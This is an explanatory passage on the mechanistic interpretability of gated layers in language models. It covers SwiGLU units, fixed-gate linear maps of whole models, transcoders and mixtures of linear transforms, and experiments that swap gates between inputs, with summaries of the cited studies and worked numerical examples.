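Language models use transformers too. A transformer keeps a vector for each token, which is a word or part of a word. Attention layers move information between tokens, feed-forward layers process each token's vector separately, and each layer adds its output to the vector. Many models, including the Llama and Qwen families, use a feed-forward layer called SwiGLU, in which each unit computes

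$$\mathrm{SiLU}(u \cdot x)\,(w \cdot x).$$

This is a GaLU with a smooth gate, so gradient descent can train the gate vector $u$ as well as the value vector $w$. But $\mathrm{SiLU}(u \cdot x)$ can be as low as −0.28 and has no upper limit, unlike a gate that stays between 0 and 1, because it is a soft gate times a value. A SwiGLU unit is therefore a soft gate times the product of two values.

So there is more than one fixed-gate map. Take a unit with $u \cdot x = x_1$ and $w \cdot x = x_2$. For the input (2, 3), its output is SiLU(2) × 3 = 1.76 × 3, or about 5.3. Holding the whole SiLU factor fixed gives the map (0, 1.76), which attributes the entire output to $x_2$. Holding $\sigma(x_1)$ and $x_2$ fixed instead gives (2.64, 0), which attributes it all to $x_1$. Both maps reproduce the output exactly. The gradient, (3.27, 1.76), gives weight to both inputs, but its inner product with the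 input is 11.8, more than twice the output.

The size of the SiLU factor matters in trained models. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) reports that suppressing the factor's large positive values worsened the performance of language models with 9 and 30 million parameters. However, models trained from the start with a bounded gate had training curves close to those of the SwiGLU models. A model trained with SwiGLU therefore relies on large gate values, but small models can learn to do without them.

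Separate gate weights don't always help, either. *GatedV* (2026) adds gates to the value vectors that attention layers pass between tokens. Multiplying each value by its own sigmoid, which needs no extra weights, lowered perplexity (a measure of prediction error on text) by 2.4% at the better learning rate. Computing the gates from separate weights gave no further improvement, whether the layer kept its full width or was narrowed to offset the extra weights. This comparison used one random seed and a small model, so separate weights might still help at larger scales.

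### What gate and value vectors do in trained models

In a ReLU unit, the gate vector and the value vector are the same, so their cosine is 1. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, measured this cosine in 12 language models with gated layers and found it close to zero for most units. Training therefore doesn't make most gated units ReLU-like. But training may not be the cause of the low cosines, since two random vectors with 3,072 entries, the size in one of the Llama models, typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

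The vector that each unit adds to the token's vector, its output vector, is more informative. In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of the units have an output vector whose cosine with the gate or value vector is above 0.5 or below −0.5, which would almost never happen by chance. In more than 80% of these units, the output vector is similar to the value vector but not to the gate vector. Such a unit strengthens something already present in the token's vector if a separate condition holds. For example, the value vector might detect "review" as a likely next word, and the gate vector might detect that a verb should come next.

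Gate and value vectors can also detect the same concept while being orthogonal. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal, but each has a cosine similarity of about 0.7 with (1, 1). A unit that uses them as gate and value vectors has a large positive output only if both coordinates are positive, which is a narrower condition than either one alone. Gerstner and Schütze call this "double checking" and suggest that it explains why so many gate and value vectors are nearly orthogonal.

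They also found a unit in OLMo-7B whose behaviour depends on slightly negative SiLU values. The unit usually makes the word "again" less likely. But when "again" is already a weak candidate, for example after "once", the SiLU factor is slightly negative and the unit makes "again" more likely. A ReLU gate would be off there, so treating SiLU as an on/off switch would miss this effect.

Gerstner and Schütze chose their examples partly for ease of interpretation, and acknowledge that other units may be less clear. They classified units by their weights alone and left experiments that disable units to future work. The alignments therefore show what the units could do, but not how much the model depends on them.

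### A whole language model with its gates held fixed

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, computed fixed-gate maps for whole language models, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma. In an attention layer, the attention weights act as the gate because they set how much of each token's value vector passes to another token. Golden held these weights fixed, along with the SiLU factors (or their GELU equivalents) and the scaling factors of the normalization layers. This leaves one matrix for each input token. Multiplying each matrix by its token's initial vector and adding the results gives the model's final output vector.

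The map reproduced the output with a relative error of about one part in a million, while the ordinary gradient failed to reproduce it. This is a useful check of the method, but the match follows from the algebra, because the models have no biases in their linear layers and only products of matrices remain once everything else is fixed. The error comes from rounding. The map is exact only for the input that supplied the gates. Golden writes that it is extremely different a short distance away, because the model has no linear regions.

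For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", the matrices' strongest directions correspond to words such as "bridge", "highway" and "Golden", and a few directions account for most of each matrix. However, each matrix depends on which factors one holds fixed, as in the SwiGLU example. Like any map that collapses many paths into one, it also hides paths that cancel each other.

### Transcoders and mixtures of linear transforms

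A fixed-gate map has to be recomputed for every input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, looked for connections that stay the same. A transcoder is a wide ReLU layer trained to imitate a feed-forward layer, with a penalty that keeps most of its units off. Each unit, or feature, has an encoder vector $e$, which determines its activation, and a decoder vector $d$, which it adds to the output. The direct contribution of feature $i$ to feature $j$ in a later layer, for the same token, is

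$$z_i(x)\,(d_i \cdot e_j).$$

The activation $z_i(x)$ depends on the input, while $d_i \cdot e_j$ is fixed after training. If the fixed part is 0.5, the contribution is 1.5 when the activation is 3 and 0 when the feature is off. The activation serves as the gate in this split, but it also includes the signal's size, because it is a ReLU gate times a pre-activation. The split therefore separates what varies with the input from what is fixed, but it does not separate on/off decisions from sizes. The fixed part corresponds to the weights along one step of a path.

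Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on GPT2-small and two Pythia models, the largest with 1.4 billion parameters. To test interpretability, they examined 50 transcoder features and 50 from a sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs a layer's activity instead of approximating its computation. Without knowing which method each feature came from, they found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 autoencoder features, too small a difference to favour either method. The fixed weights also helped them interpret features without looking at example text. One feature's weights were largest for word endings such as "owsky" and "kowski", which suggested that it detects Polish surnames. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) uses the same split for models trained on single-cell data.

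A transcoder's units can be too narrow for some computations. In 2025, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, described transcoders that had broken addition into a long list of special cases, such as one feature for a 6 plus a 9. Their alternative, from the AI company Anthropic, is a mixture of linear transforms, or MOLT:

$$f(x) = \sum_t \varphi(e_t \cdot x - b_t)\; U_t V_t\, x .$$

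The factor $\varphi(e_t \cdot x - b_t)$ is the gate, and it is zero for most transforms. The value is a whole matrix, $U_t V_t$, applied to the input. This structure is closer to a GaLU than a transcoder is, because the gate has its own weights, although the gate can again vary in size.

Lindsey and colleagues trained MOLTs and transcoders to imitate the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku. With the same number of active components, even the smallest MOLTs were more accurate than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much computation. In another model, MOLTs' gradients also matched the original layer's more closely. But counting active components favours MOLTs, because one active transform can write in up to 512 directions, while one active transcoder feature writes in only one.

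The gates were also easier to interpret than the values. Lindsey and colleagues could describe when a transform was active about as well as they could for a transcoder feature. One transform, for example, was active on Spanish text. They found it harder to tell what the matrices did, although tracing them for particular inputs helped. They present all of this as preliminary.

### Swapping gates between inputs

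We can test how much a language model's gates determine by running the model on one input with the gates from another. Golden's steering experiment comes close to this test. It takes an intermediate layer's fixed-gate matrix for "The Golden Gate", applies it to the signals from a new text, and mixes the result into the model's own. Given "Here is a painting of the", a Qwen model steered this way continued with the Golden Gate Bridge. There are only a few pilot examples, and the matrix contains the weights as well as the gates, so the experiment does not transfer the gates alone.

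Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, ran a cleaner test on a new type of feed-forward layer. A gating network chooses a few units from a large pool, eight in each of several parallel groups, and gives each a numerical gate. The units are linear, so the layer is a linear map once the gates are fixed. At four training budgets, language models with this layer had perplexity competitive with or better than that of models with standard layers, including SwiGLU. Adding a ReLU to the units raised perplexity from 18.2 to 21.1. As in a deep gated network, the values don't need their own nonlinearity when separate gates provide one.

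For the swap, Schug trained a four-layer model on simple children's stories and used prompts such as "The turtle was", where the expected next word is "slow". While the model processed one noun, Schug replaced its gates with those from another noun's prompt and measured how far the prediction moved toward the other noun's adjective, on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means a complete switch. The effects were moderate, but larger when Schug swapped the gates at the noun than at the last word, and larger for all layers together than for any single layer.

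The gates therefore influence which fact the model recalls, but they don't fully determine it. Schug suggests that other parts of the network, such as the vectors that represent the words, also store these facts. The swap also leaves the original noun's signals in place. The gates have numerical values, so replacing them transfers more than an on/off pattern. Keeping the gates and replacing the signals would show which of the two matters more.

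The claim that gates dominate in image classifiers rests on an experiment that froze a trained network's gates and trained new values behind them. None of these language-model studies repeats that experiment. In a SwiGLU model, it would have to reduce each gate to one bit, because copying the SiLU factor would also copy its size. It would also need a baseline with random gates and a decision on whether attention weights count as gates. Without such a test, it remains unknown whether gating patterns carry most of what a language model has learned.
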